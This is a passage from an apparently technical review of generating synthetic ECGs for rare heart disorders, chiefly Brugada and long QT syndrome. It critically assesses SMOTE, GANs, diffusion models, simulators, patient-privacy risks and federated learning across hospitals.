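Researchers who have too few Brugada cases can generate artificial ones, as well as pretraining on other people's ECGs. A computer can turn 44 cases into 4,400 in an afternoon, but how useful the extra cases are depends on where the information in them comes from.

### Altering real ECGs

The simplest method, data augmentation, alters a real ECG in ways that should not affect the diagnosis, for instance by adding random noise or a slow wave that imitates the effect of breathing, and keeps the original label. Training on the altered copies teaches the network to give the same score whether or not a trace is noisy.

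The method fails when the alteration affects the diagnosis. Suppose the program adds a breathing wave, at 15 breaths a minute, to a normal ECG. A wave that swings 0.2 millivolts either side of the baseline shifts the trace by at most 0.03 millivolts in the tenth of a second between the start of the QRS complex and the J point. A wave that swings 1 millivolt either side can shift it by up to 0.16 millivolts, close to the 0.2-millivolt threshold for a type 1 pattern, but the copy is still labelled "normal".

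Blanking leads, another common alteration, can erase the sign. A program that blanks three of the 12 leads at random removes both V1 and V2 in about one copy in 22. The network is then trained to recognise Brugada syndrome from a trace that has lost most of the evidence for it. Altering the frequencies in a signal is also risky, because the QRS complex carries much of its energy between 7 and 25 cycles a second, according to *Angular Gaussian Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Electrocardiogram Arrhythmia Diagnosis* (2026).

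Saleh and colleagues used noise and baseline drift only to make the paired copies for contrastive learning. They did not use altered copies to enlarge their set of Brugada cases, because a recording with a distorted ST segment might no longer match its label.

Augmentation is better supported when it imitates recording conditions. *GenECG* (Bodagh, Tun and colleagues, 2025) turned all 21,799 PTB-XL recordings into images resembling photographs of paper ECGs, with uneven paper and varying light and camera angles. A network trained on clean images separated normal from abnormal ECGs with an AUC of 0.647 on 79 real images with similar flaws. After fine-tuning on 172 of the artificial photographs, its AUC rose to 0.821. Those 172 also came from people whose ECGs were not in the original training data, which may explain part of the gain. The method could be useful for rare disorders because many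 older cases survive only on paper.

### SMOTE

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) makes new cases from pairs of real ones. The program takes a Brugada beat xᵢ, finds a similar Brugada beat xⱼ, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and computes

x_new = xᵢ + u(xⱼ − xᵢ)

at every point of every lead. If the ST segment stands at 0.20 millivolts in one beat and 0.30 in the other, and u is 0.4, the new beat has 0.24. The output is a beat somewhere on the straight line between its two parents, labelled "Brugada".

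SMOTE creates each new beat by interpolating between two similar real beats, so it cannot produce a higher ST segment than any patient had. It can still produce shapes that no heart makes. For example, if the T wave peaks at different times in the two real beats, the new beat may have two low humps. When each patient supplies a dozen beats, the most similar beat is often the same patient's next heartbeat, so the new beat is nearly a copy.

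Interpolation also reduces noise, because the random noise in two separate beats partly cancels. The new beat keeps on average two-thirds of the noise variance, since (1 − u)² + u² averages 2/3. If a program interpolates only the Brugada beats, a cleaner trace becomes a sign of Brugada syndrome, which would be a shortcut like the one in the Turin dataset.

Saleh and colleagues used SMOTE to raise the number of Brugada beats from 594 to 1,772, roughly matching the non-cases, so two-thirds of the Brugada beats in training were artificial. A specialist reviewed all the artificial beats and found them plausible. The researchers then trained nine versions of their model with and without these beats.

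| Pretraining | Accuracy, without → with SMOTE | AUC, without → with | Mimics wrongly flagged (of 611), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% → 92.1% | 0.962 → 0.964 | 157 → 187 |
| Labelled, PTB-XL | 92.4% → 93.5% | 0.971 → 0.976 | 362 → 45 |
| Labelled, Zhongshan | 95.4% → 95.6% | 0.981 → 0.981 | 122 → 418 |
| SimCLR, PTB-XL | 92.7% → 91.8% | 0.957 → 0.959 | 30 → 23 |
| SimCLR, Hammersmith | 93.2% → 91.8% | 0.970 → 0.966 | 339 → 351 |
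| SimCLR, Zhongshan | 91.2% → 91.1% | 0.950 → 0.940 | 220 → 67 |
| MoCo, PTB-XL | 90.5% → 90.5% | 0.940 → 0.929 | 171 → 218 |
| MoCo, Hammersmith | 91.2% → 92.3% | 0.949 → 0.967 | 272 → 140 |
| MoCo, Zhongshan | 90.0% → 91.0% | 0.955 → 0.963 | 8 → 33 |

Accuracy rose in four versions and fell in four, and the average change was 0.1 percentage points. Sensitivity rose in seven of the nine versions, while specificity fell in six. Training on more Brugada beats tends to raise every score the model outputs, and lowering the threshold could have had much the same effect. False alarms on the Vanderbilt mimics rose in five versions and fell in four, sometimes by hundreds. Nobody has checked whether the missing noise contributed to these changes.

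With 80% of the data used for training, SMOTE increased the number of Brugada beats from 1,989 to 5,653, again without consistent benefit. Saleh and colleagues also plotted real and artificial beats on a map that places similar beats close together. The artificial beats fell among the real ones. They interpreted this as a sign that the artificial beats were plausible and added little variety.

### Generative models

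A generative model is a neural network trained to produce new recordings that resemble its training examples. ECG researchers mostly use variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder reduces each real ECG to a short code, in which every entry is a range with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The program draws a random value from each range, and the decoder turns these values back into an ECG. Training minimises

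loss = reconstruction error + Σ ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt ECG is from the original. The sum is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, so minimising it pulls the codes of all ECGs towards one standard bell curve. Researchers can then draw random numbers from that curve and have the decoder turn them into new ECGs. Because many slightly different ECGs end up with similar codes, the decoder tends to produce something like their average, with blunted peaks.

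The autoencoder that Saleh and colleagues built reproduced some of the waveforms within single leads, but its leads were inconsistent with one another, which is a worse fault. After an expert review, the researchers left its ECGs out of training. All 12 leads record the same heart, and some are exact sums of others. Lead II always equals lead I plus lead III, so an ECG with 0.5 millivolts in lead I, 0.4 in lead III and 0.6 rather than 0.9 in lead II at the same instant cannot come from a human body.

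Other autoencoders have done better with an easier task. *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* describes one that filled in the missing leads of a real three-lead recording, so every ECG it produced was based on a patient's own heartbeat. Three cardiologists could not distinguish its output from real ECGs, with accuracies of 52%, 44% and 44% on 50 samples.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator with a second network called the discriminator. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine*, describe the training as a repeated cycle:

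1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of ECGs.
2. The discriminator receives these along with real ECGs and gives each a score D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the ECG is real.
3. The program adjusts the discriminator so that real ECGs score higher and generated ones lower.
4. The program then holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that its ECGs score higher.

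Both adjustments act on the same quantity, V:

V = average of ln D(real) + average of ln(1 − D(generated))

If the discriminator scores real ECGs 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, V is −0.33. If it can no longer tell them apart and scores everything 0.5, V is −1.39. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

The generator and discriminator can fall out of balance, and then training oscillates without settling. Another common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of ECG that score well. A generator of Brugada ECGs might produce many versions of one textbook pattern but no borderline cases. A shortage of real ECGs makes training harder still, because the discriminator can memorise a few dozen of them. Even with plenty of data, many generated beats are poor. Adib, Afghah and Prevost (2025), in *Synthetic ECG signal generation using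 generative neural networks*, trained five designs on a collection with about 90,000 normal heartbeats. By their own measure, the most productive design generated acceptable beats 72% of the time.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, the program mixes a real ECG x₀ with random noise ε:

x = √α × x₀ + √(1 − α) × ε

With α at 0.64, the mixture x is 0.8 times the ECG plus 0.6 times the noise ε. The network receives x and estimates ε at every noise level, from a nearly clean trace (α near 1) to pure noise (α near 0). To make a new ECG, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. Training is steadier than for a GAN because no second network competes with the first, but producing each ECG takes longer.

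Researchers can steer a diffusion model by giving it a description along with the noise. *DiffuSETS* (2025) generates 12-lead ECGs from written clinical reports and patient details. Such a model could produce an ECG for the words "Brugada syndrome", but the ECG's accuracy would depend on how many Brugada ECGs the model was trained on. In *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (2025), adding details such as age improved average signal quality but may have introduced systematic distortions in rare or complex cases.

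### The Lugano comparison

The most direct test of a generative model for Brugada syndrome is reported in a conference abstract by Zanchi, Conte and Faraci (2026), *Enhancing rare cardiac disease classification with GAN-augmented supervised and self-supervised learning*. The Lugano researchers cut ECGs from 87 patients and 207 controls into 23,390 four-second segments. They trained one GAN for type 1 patterns and another for the saddle-shaped type 2 patterns, then used generated ECGs to increase the Brugada data by 25%, 50% or 75%. For comparison, they pretrained the same kind of network on 1.7 million unlabelled segments with two self-supervised methods, InfoNCE (a contrastive loss) and VICReg.

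| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real ECGs only | 93.5 ± 0.7% | 79.7 ± 1.8% |
| With 75% generated Brugada data | 94.7 ± 0.8% | 81.4 ± 2.0% |
| Pretrained with InfoNCE | 94.0 ± 1.7% | 78.3 ± 2.8% |
| Pretrained with VICReg | 93.0 ± 1.9% | 75.6 ± 4.2% |

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. It is high only when both are.

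The generated ECGs raised the AUC by 1.2 points and F1 by 1.7 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations across training runs, a network trained with generated ECGs would have a higher AUC than a baseline network in about 87% of random pairings, and a higher F1 in about 74%. The generated ECGs therefore probably had some effect on this test set, but it was small, and it may be partly luck because the 75% version was the best of three.

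The choice of patients matters more. If the test set was a fifth of the patients, it contained about 17 people with Brugada syndrome, and an AUC of 94% would have a standard error of about four points. The networks were probably tested on the same patients, so the difference between their scores is more certain than either score, but the abstract gives no confidence interval for it.

Zanchi, Conte and Faraci conclude that both approaches can improve detection, but their figures don't support this for self-supervised learning. VICReg had a lower AUC and F1 than the baseline, and InfoNCE gained half a point of AUC but lost 1.4 points of F1. VICReg's gain was larger at New York University, but the baseline there was weaker.

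### Generated ECGs that experts take for real

Much of the case for generated ECGs rests on how real they look. Zanchi, Monachino and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic electrocardiograms for Brugada syndrome*, trained a GAN on recordings from 21 patients and showed 2,244 ECGs, half of them generated, to seven Brugada specialists, each with more than 15 years' experience. The specialists sorted them into real and synthetic with 40% accuracy, and with 42% accuracy when they repeated the task at least two hours later.

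In the first round, the specialists called 78% of the generated ECGs real but only 58% of the real ones, so their accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. The generated ECGs may have looked more typical than those of patients, whose patterns are often faint or mixed with noise. The specialists varied so much that the low accuracy could also be due to chance. Some barely agreed with their own answers from one round to the next, and kappa values ranged from −0.12 to 0.80 across the specialists.

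Passing expert review does not show that the artificial ECGs are useful for training. Specialists judge one trace at a time, so they cannot assess the variety across the whole set, which a network learns from. A generator that produced the same convincing Brugada ECG every time would pass, and so would one that copied its training patients exactly. A network can also pick up differences between real and artificial ECGs that are too small to see, such as a change in noise level. The artificial beats in the SMOTE experiment had also passed expert review, but they brought no consistent gain.

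An earlier paper from the same group, *Introducing a Comprehensive Framework for Synthetic ECG Validation* (2024), proposed a fuller evaluation using visual inspection, waveform measurements, similarity metrics and expert scores. All four compare generated ECGs with real ones, but a researcher training a diagnostic model needs to know whether the generated ECGs improve it.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

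In one such check, now common, researchers set aside some real patients and train the generator on the others. They then train one diagnostic network only on generated ECGs and another of the same kind on the real ECGs that the generator learned from, and test both on the patients they set aside. If the two networks score about the same, the generated ECGs have kept most of what is useful for diagnosis. *Generating Synthetic Mixed-type Longitudinal Electronic Health Records for Artificial Intelligent Applications* (2021) used this check on hospital records.

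The generator must not train on the test patients, because otherwise features of their ECGs can reach the diagnostic network through the artificial recordings, even if no real test recording is in the training set. SMOTE can also leak test data if researchers interpolate before splitting the data, because a new beat may combine a training beat with a test beat.

A generator that copied its training ECGs would score perfectly on this check, and a test on 15 real patients still gives a wide confidence interval. The check also doesn't show whether adding generated ECGs to real ones helps. Testing that requires comparing a network trained on both with one trained only on real ECGs, with the rare cases weighted more heavily.

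A measure of coverage can help detect mode collapse. *A Usable GAN-Based Tool for Synthetic ECG Generation in Cardiac Amyloidosis Research* (2026) proposes calculating the share of real beats that have a generated beat nearby, meaning within the 95th percentile of distances between pairs of real beats. The paper describes a planned test of whether generated ECGs improve the detection of amyloidosis, but reports no results.

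### ECGs computed from equations

Researchers can simulate ECGs without recordings from patients with the disorder. They write what they know about the heart as equations, choose parameter values, and compute the resulting ECG.

The simplest simulators draw the trace directly. Nonaka and Seita (2026), in *Boosting ECG Classification Performance by Pre-training with Synthesized Data*, build each heartbeat in lead II from five bell-shaped bumps, one for each of the P, Q, R, S and T waves:

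x(t) = Σ a × exp(−½((t − μ)/σ)²)

Here a is the height of the bump, μ its position within the beat and σ its width. The program varies these numbers at random, repeats the beat for ten seconds, and adds noise and baseline drift. For the Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern, it shortens the gap before the QRS complex and adds a sixth bump, the slow initial rise that the extra pathway causes. The program draws the height of the T wave from a bell curve with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.50, so nearly one in five artificial "normal" ECGs would implausibly start out with an inverted T wave.

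Nonaka and Seita then tested ten network designs on real German ECGs from PTB-XL. They trained each design in three ways: on real ECGs, on 10,000 artificial ones, and on the artificial ones followed by fine-tuning on the real ones. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the ten designs.

| Condition | Real cases in training | Real cases in test | Real only | Artificial only | Artificial, then real |
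|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial flutter | 35 | 12 | 0.665 | 0.076 | 0.851 |
| Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern | 44 | 15 | 0.146 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| Extra ventricular beats | 659 | 206 | 0.856 | 0.222 | 0.896 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 968 | 303 | 0.943 | 0.494 | 0.926 |

Models trained only on artificial ECGs performed very poorly, but pretraining on the same ECGs helped when there were few real cases. The benefit of pretraining grew when Nonaka and Seita deliberately reduced the number of real cases, in some runs to one. A set of artificial ECGs can therefore fail the train-on-synthetic check and still be useful for pretraining.

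The gains may partly reflect the threshold, which Nonaka and Seita fixed at 0.5. For the Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern, the best network trained on real cases alone ranked the cases well, with an average precision of about 0.77. But no network trained this way had an F1 above 0.23, so 0.5 was a poor threshold. For atrial flutter, pretraining improved F1 by 33% and average precision by only 4%. Choosing a better threshold on the validation patients might have brought much of the same gain without any artificial ECGs. The tests had only 12 and 15 real cases, so the size of the remaining benefit is uncertain.

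More elaborate simulators use a three-dimensional model of a heart inside a chest to compute how the electrical impulse spreads through the muscle and what voltage it produces at each electrode. The leads are consistent with one another because they all come from the same simulated heart, and the label is certain because the researchers chose the disease. *MedalCare-XL* is a public set of 16,900 ECGs made this way, divided equally between healthy hearts and seven kinds of disease.

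Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, used 8,842 simulated ECGs to train a network to find the extra electrical pathway in Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, which doctors need to locate before destroying it. The network identified the correct heart region out of 24 more than 95% of the time. The training and test ECGs all came from a virtual copy of one healthy person's heart and chest. Two sets of rules designed for real patients reached 76% and 72% on the simulated ECGs, but the network had the advantage of training on the same virtual heart. Ragonesi and colleagues say they still have to test the network on other virtual hearts and on patients.

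A simulator also reflects its makers' theory of the disease. The mechanism of the Wolff-Parkinson-White pattern is well understood, but that of the Brugada pattern is still disputed. Researchers simulating the Brugada pattern would have to choose an explanation, and a network trained on the simulated recordings would learn that explanation even if it were wrong.

Evidence from real patients with rare disorders is even scarcer for diffusion models, because most published tests use more common conditions. *SE-Diff* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a heart simulator. It tests the artificial beats by adding them to a heartbeat classifier's training data, which has few labels and unequal class sizes.

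### Can a generator add information?

There is strong reason to expect little from a generator trained on 44 Brugada patients, because everything it can produce comes from those patients and from the assumptions built into its design. The formal version of this point is the data-processing inequality from information theory, under which no computation on data can increase the information they contain about their source.

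Generated ECGs can even make chance findings look reliable. If 8 of the 44 patients happen to have the harmless notch described earlier, which occurs in 10% of people, a faithful generator would put it in about 800 of 4,400 artificial Brugada ECGs, although the true rate would give only 440. A network trained on these ECGs would treat the notch as a well-established sign of the syndrome, as would a statistician who forgot that the ECGs were artificial.

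Supporters of artificial ECGs can accept all this and still defend them on practical grounds, because a network trained on 44 patients uses the available information badly and extra examples may help it use more. In Nonaka and Seita's experiment on atrial flutter, pretraining on artificial ECGs roughly halved the spread between runs for most network designs. In the Lugano results, however, the standard deviations were slightly larger with generated ECGs than without. The benefit also shrinks as real cases are added. In *Improving Myocardial Infarction Detection via Synthetic ECG Pretraining* (2025), pretraining on artificial heart-attack ECGs raised the AUC from 83.1% to 86.6% when real ones were scarcest, but with all the real ones the AUC was 92.6% with pretraining and 92.7% without.

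Balancing the classes is a weaker reason for using artificial recordings. A network trained on three non-cases for every case may learn to give everyone low scores. Adding artificial cases corrects this, but so does multiplying the loss on each real case by three, which needs no extra computation or artificial data. Both methods triple the odds of disease that the network learns, so its scores no longer match the true risk. A person with a one-in-four chance of disease would get a score near 0.5.

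The best defence of artificial recordings applies to simulation and to generators with built-in rules, because they add knowledge that did not come from the 44 patients, such as the relation between leads I, II and III or the effect of an extra pathway on the QRS complex. The data-processing inequality does not limit this added knowledge. Simulation can even supply labels that no hospital has. In *Cardiac parameter estimation from electrocardiograms based on inversion of physical simulator behavior*, Nishikimi, Shiraki and colleagues (2026) wanted a network to estimate properties of the heart's ion channels from an ECG. No real ECGs are paired with those values, so they generated the pairs with a simulator.

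Artificial ECGs are also useful for testing a trained network. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz suggest raising the ST segment in small steps, or imitating misplaced electrodes, to find the point at which a model's answer changes. For a Brugada model, a researcher could take normal ECGs and raise the ST segment in V1 and V2 without giving it the coved shape. A model that started flagging them as Brugada would be following rule B, the faulty rule that also flags heart attacks.

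### Copying a patient

Hospitals hope to share artificial ECGs where they cannot share real ones. Adib and colleagues state that a GAN leaves no link between its output and the patients whose data trained it. The generator receives no real ECGs directly, but its training feedback depends on them, and a generative model with enough weights can memorise its training examples. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024) reports copies of patients' scans among supposedly new images and warns that someone with partial information about a patient could trace a copy back to that person.

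A membership inference attack is an attempt to establish whether a known person's record was in the training data. In the version described in *Personalized Heart Disease Detection via ECG Digital Twin Generation* (2024), the attacker has someone's ECG and measures its distance from each artificial one. If any distance falls below a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training set. This would reveal little for most medical datasets, but if the generator was trained only on Brugada patients, it reveals the diagnosis and suggests that the person's parents and children may also be at risk.

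A generator is more likely to copy its training recordings when they come from few patients. A model trained on thousands of people lowers its loss most by learning what they have in common, whereas a model trained on 44 can memorise each of them. The study of hospital records that used the train-on-synthetic check also ran membership attacks, which became more accurate as the generator's training set shrank.

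A simple safeguard is to measure the distance from each artificial ECG to the nearest training patient and to the nearest real patient not used in training. If the training patients are consistently closer, the generator is copying them. SMOTE would do badly on this check because it places each new beat at a uniformly random point on the line between two real beats. About one new beat in five therefore falls in the first or last tenth of that line, close to a real beat, so a hospital should treat the whole set as patient data. Simulated ECGs based on textbook values do not carry this risk, but a virtual heart modelled on one person does describe that person.

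Differential privacy formally guarantees a limit on how much a model can reveal about any one patient. During training, the program limits each patient's effect on the model and adds enough random noise to hide it. A little noise is enough with 4,400 patients, but with 44 each patient's share of the total is a hundred times larger, and the noise needed to hide one patient may also hide the signs of the disease.

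The specialists' misjudgement of the Brugada ECGs also raises the concern that artificial recordings could enter clinical files or teaching material unnoticed. Zanchi and colleagues recommend clear labelling and suggest adding deliberate artefacts to generated ECGs so that they can be recognised. These marks would have to be removed before a model is trained on the ECGs, because if only the Brugada cases carried them, the model could learn to detect the marks instead of the disorder.

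## Pooling patients across hospitals

Synthetic recordings from a generator trained on 44 Brugada patients are still based on only 44 patients. More real cases exist, but most are at other hospitals. Hospitals can combine their cases by publishing recordings, by sending them to a shared registry, or through federated learning, in which they keep their recordings and exchange only a model's parameters.

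### Open datasets and registries

A hospital makes an open dataset by removing names and other identifying details from its recordings and posting them for anyone to download. Brugada-HUCA is one example. The hospital's ethics board has to agree, and in some countries the patients do too. Outside researchers can then check a published result, or compare two methods on the same patients, without asking permission. But if a patient later withdraws consent, the hospital can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. Users also can't see the medical charts, so they can't settle whether the seven atypical cases in Brugada-HUCA really have Brugada syndrome.

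A disease registry controls access to patient data more tightly. Clinics enrol patients, usually with written consent, and send an agreed set of details to a central database. Researchers apply to a committee, which decides who may use the data and for what. Because the clinics agree on definitions first, labels from different hospitals mean roughly the same thing. Registries grow slowly, though, and mostly include people whom a specialist already suspected of having the disorder.

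Population studies such as UK Biobank, which follows about half a million British volunteers, largely avoid that selection. *Multimodal fusion learning for long QT syndrome pathogenic genotypes* (2024) trained a model on ECGs and health records from UK Biobank, then fine-tuned it on a more racially diverse group. It counted anyone with a disease-causing variant in a long QT gene as a case, whether or not a doctor had suspected the syndrome. This label is looser than a clinical diagnosis, because some carriers never develop a long QT interval or symptoms.

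### Long QT syndrome at one hospital and at several

Bos, Ackerman and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic (2021) used ECGs from 967 people with long QT syndrome and 1,092 whom the clinic had assessed and discharged without the diagnosis, according to Physician's Weekly. They trained a convolutional network on 60% of the patients, validated it on 10%, and tested it on the other 30%, about 618 people. The network's AUC was 0.900 overall and 0.863 among people whose QT interval looked normal, according to Leone, O'Sullivan and Bravo-Jaimes (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Electrocardiography*. *Machine Learning 'Sniffs' Out Long QT Otherwise Unseen on ECG*, a TCTMD news report on the study, gives AUCs of 0.82 and 0.74 for the QTc alone in the same two groups.

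In *Deep Learning-Augmented ECG Analysis for Screening and Genotype Prediction* (2024), Jiang, Cheung and colleagues analysed 4,521 ECGs from 990 patients, using the Canadian registry of the Hearts in Rhythm Organization (HiRO), which enrols people with suspected inherited rhythm disorders. The cases carried a harmful or probably harmful variant in one of the two genes behind types 1 and 2 of long QT syndrome. The researchers built their network at two hospitals, then tested it on patients from four others and on a separate group at the Montreal Heart Institute.

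| | Mayo Clinic | Four other HiRO hospitals | Montreal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | about 618 | 101 | 406 |
| Source | Same clinic as the training data | Same registry, different hospitals | High-risk patients and gene-negative controls |
| Network's AUC (95% interval) | 0.90 (0.88–0.93) | 0.93 (0.89–0.96) | 0.81 (0.80–0.85) |
| AUC of the QTc alone | 0.82 (0.79–0.86) | – | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) |

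The registry allowed an external test at the four hospitals, which had supplied no training data. These hospitals had patients both with and without the syndrome, so Jiang and colleagues could measure missed cases and false alarms in the same test. The Mayo network had no external test, and Leone and colleagues list its reliance on one centre as a limitation. Other papers do not always use "external" to mean a different hospital. In *pedQTNet* (2026), Ruiz, Asztalos and colleagues use it for a test on 200 later ECGs from the same children's hospital that supplied their training data.

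The two Canadian hospitals together had fewer than 990 patients, so pooling them produced a smaller training set than Mayo's, which had about 1,235. It also remains uncertain how well a network finds concealed cases. Among patients with a normal or borderline QTc at the four hospitals, sensitivity was 0.78, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.95, about as wide as 18 cases would give. Type 3 was excluded.

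The lower AUC in Montreal probably reflects the patients more than the network. The QTc does not depend on training, so its AUC is a rough measure of how hard a group is to diagnose. That AUC was 0.08 lower in Montreal than at Mayo, and the networks' AUC was 0.09 lower. The networks' advantage over the QTc was therefore similar, at 0.08 at Mayo and 0.07 in Montreal. The comparison is loose because the networks and case definitions differed. The printed interval for the Montreal AUC is suspiciously lopsided. With 406 people, half of them cases, the usual approximation would give about 0.77 to 0.85.

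Some reviews report these results wrongly. Jalkh, AlJaroudi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Cardiology*, give the Canadian network's AUC as 0.74, which is the AUC for the QTc. They also write that the network's performance declined for type 3, although the study covered only types 1 and 2. A reader comparing that 0.74 with Mayo's 0.900 would conclude that the Canadian network was hardly better than measuring the QT interval.

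Both studies share a weakness that adding more specialist clinics would not fix. Ackerman told TCTMD that the Mayo network had been trained only on people who came in for evaluation, which is different from screening schoolchildren or athletes. Mayo researchers have since used a much broader comparison group, with 361,069 controls in a 2025 study described by Jalkh and colleagues. The network in that study distinguished inherited long QT syndrome from QT prolongation with other causes at an AUC of 0.896. A single large hospital can therefore add ordinary patients from its own archive, but it needs partners to add many more rare cases.

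### Different drugs, gene tests and file formats

For Brugada syndrome, researchers want to predict the result of a drug test from the resting ECG, because the test can provoke a dangerous rhythm. *Deep learning unmasks the ECG signature of Brugada syndrome* reports an AUC of 0.934 on validation data from a fairly small database. The network mentioned earlier, trained on 1,188 people tested with ajmaline, reached 0.805. Simple measurements carry some of the same information, so any network should have to outperform them. In *ECG Markers of Positive Drug Challenge With Ajmaline*, Tülümen, Kruska and colleagues (2025) studied 221 consecutive patients, 93 of whom tested positive. The S wave in lead II (the dip at the end of the QRS complex) lasted 36 milliseconds on average in patients who tested positive, compared with 22 in the others.

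The newest attempt is a multicentre study, *Brugada syndrome* (2026), which used self-supervised learning on images of ECGs to predict the drug response. A speaker from University Hospital Münster in Germany presented it at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026, but the congress's public page gives no results. Using images lets hospitals contribute whatever their machines print, including old paper traces. However, the grid, typeface and arrangement of the leads can all reveal which hospital made the image.

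Hospitals also use different drugs to provoke the Brugada pattern. Ajmaline does this better than flecainide or procainamide, according to *T-Peak to T-End Interval for Prediction of Positive Response to Ajmaline Challenge* (Thapanasuta, Chokesuwattanaskul and colleagues, 2022). Patients in the Canadian registry received procainamide (*Safety, Utility, and Outcomes of Procainamide Challenge*, 2025). A negative procainamide test in Canada is therefore weaker evidence against Brugada syndrome than a negative ajmaline test in Germany.

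As a hypothetical example, suppose two hospitals each test 200 people, 100 of whom have the syndrome, and neither has any false positives. Ajmaline reveals the pattern in 90 of the 100 at the first hospital, and a weaker drug reveals it in 50 of the 100 at the second. On the pooled data, a network that learned only to tell the hospitals apart would reach an AUC of 0.61. The second hospital would also label 50 people with the syndrome as non-cases, and training on those labels would lower the network's scores for similar patients.

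Gene tests cause the same problem. *Clinical profile and prognosis of brugada syndrome SCN5A variant carriers* (2026) covers people who carry a damaging variant in the main Brugada gene but had a negative drug test. A hospital that labels by gene would count them as cases, but one that labels by drug test would not.

Differences in file format can cause similar problems. The code for the Canadian network, *AI Long QT ECG analysis*, accepts exports from one storage system, General Electric's MUSE, and converts each recording to 2,500 points, the correct number for ten seconds at 250 measurements a second. If a hospital exported 12-second recordings, this conversion would shorten every interval by a sixth, and a QT of 480 milliseconds would appear as 400. If that hospital had supplied mostly controls, the shortened intervals would become a false sign of health. According to the code's instructions,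 users should also check each ECG by hand for missing leads, noise and corrupted files, which takes staff time at every hospital.

### Federated averaging

When hospitals cannot send recordings out at all, they can still train one network together. The standard method, federated averaging, repeats a cycle many times:

1. A central server sends the network's current weights to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the network on its own patients for a while.
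3. Each hospital sends its new weights back, and the recordings stay where they are.
4. The server averages the weights and begins the next round.

The average is

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from hospital k, nₖ is the number of training examples there, and n is the total over all hospitals. Suppose three hospitals have 5, 12 and 40 Brugada cases, the server counts only cases in nₖ, and each hospital returns a different value for the same weight in the network.

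| Hospital | Cases | Share of the average | Its value for the weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8.8% | 0.9 | 0.079 |
| B | 12 | 21.1% | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| C | 40 | 70.2% | 0.1 | 0.070 |
| Average | 57 | 100% | | 0.254 |

Weighting the hospitals equally would have given 0.5. The result is much closer to C's value, so the shared network mostly follows C's patients and machines. That is reasonable if the three hospitals see similar patients, since C has the most data, but it serves A's patients poorly if they differ from the others, for instance in ancestry.

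Researchers usually count all training recordings, including controls, which can reverse the order of the hospitals' shares. If A adds 5,000 controls to its 5 cases, B adds 300 and C adds 160, the shares become 91%, 6% and 4%. The hospital with 70% of the Brugada patients then has almost no influence on how the network recognises them. The hospitals should choose which count to use for nₖ before training starts.

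In federated learning, if each hospital takes a single training step per round, using all its recordings, averaging the resulting weights gives exactly the same result as training on the pooled data. This requires many exchanges of weights, so hospitals usually save time by taking many steps between exchanges. The weights then drift apart as each network fits its own hospital's patients, and the averaged network may not fit any hospital's patients well.

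Drift is worst at a hospital with only cases. A network's output layer adds a constant to every patient's score before converting the total to a number between 0 and 1. If the constant is 0, an ECG with no informative features scores 0.5. Training on cases raises the constant, and training on controls lowers it. Suppose C is a specialist clinic with no controls. With a step size of 1, five training steps at C raise the constant from 0 to 1.6, and the uninformative ECG then scores 0.83. If the constant stays at 0 in A and B, and C has a weight of 0.70 in the average, the averaged constant is about 1.1 and the same ECG scores 0.75 at all three hospitals. In the next round, training at A and B will lower the constant and training at C will raise it again.

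Training at C also strengthens the model's response to anything C's recordings share, such as noise from its ECG machine. Taking one step per round would fix the drift but not this problem, because a model trained on pooled data would learn the same shortcut. C needs controls recorded on its own machines. These should be easy to find, since any hospital with an ECG machine has normal recordings and some from conditions that mimic the disorder.

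*Label-Aware Federated Learning Improves ECG Classification in Heterogeneous Hospital Settings*, by Dege and Hoog Antink, attributes the difficulties of standard federated methods partly to differences in patients, recording conditions and the mix of diagnoses, and proposes a method that takes the labels into account. Another approach lets each hospital keep part of the network for itself. *Federated Learning for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* reviews ECG studies that personalise the model in a similar way because a single shared model often fails to suit everybody. This approach is less promising for a hospital like A, because an output layer of 769 weights fitted to five cases would overfit badly.

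### What the parameters reveal

In federated training, the recordings stay at each hospital, but the model updates sent to the server can still leak information about patients. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of ECG models, lists this leakage among the approach's open problems. The server holds both the weights it sent out and the weights the hospital returned, which is enough to estimate the gradients computed from that hospital's patient data.

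In the simplest case, a network with one layer that multiplies each voltage by a weight and adds a constant, the ECG can be calculated from those gradients. For a single recording, the gradient for each weight is (p − y) × voltage, and the gradient for the constant is p − y, where p is the score and y is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. Dividing each weight's gradient by the constant's gradient gives the voltage.

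If a Brugada patient scores 0.3, the constant's gradient is −0.7. The gradient for a point where the trace is 0.20 millivolts is −0.14, and dividing that by −0.7 recovers the 0.20. Repeating the division for every point rebuilds the whole trace, and the minus sign on the constant's gradient shows that the patient is a case.

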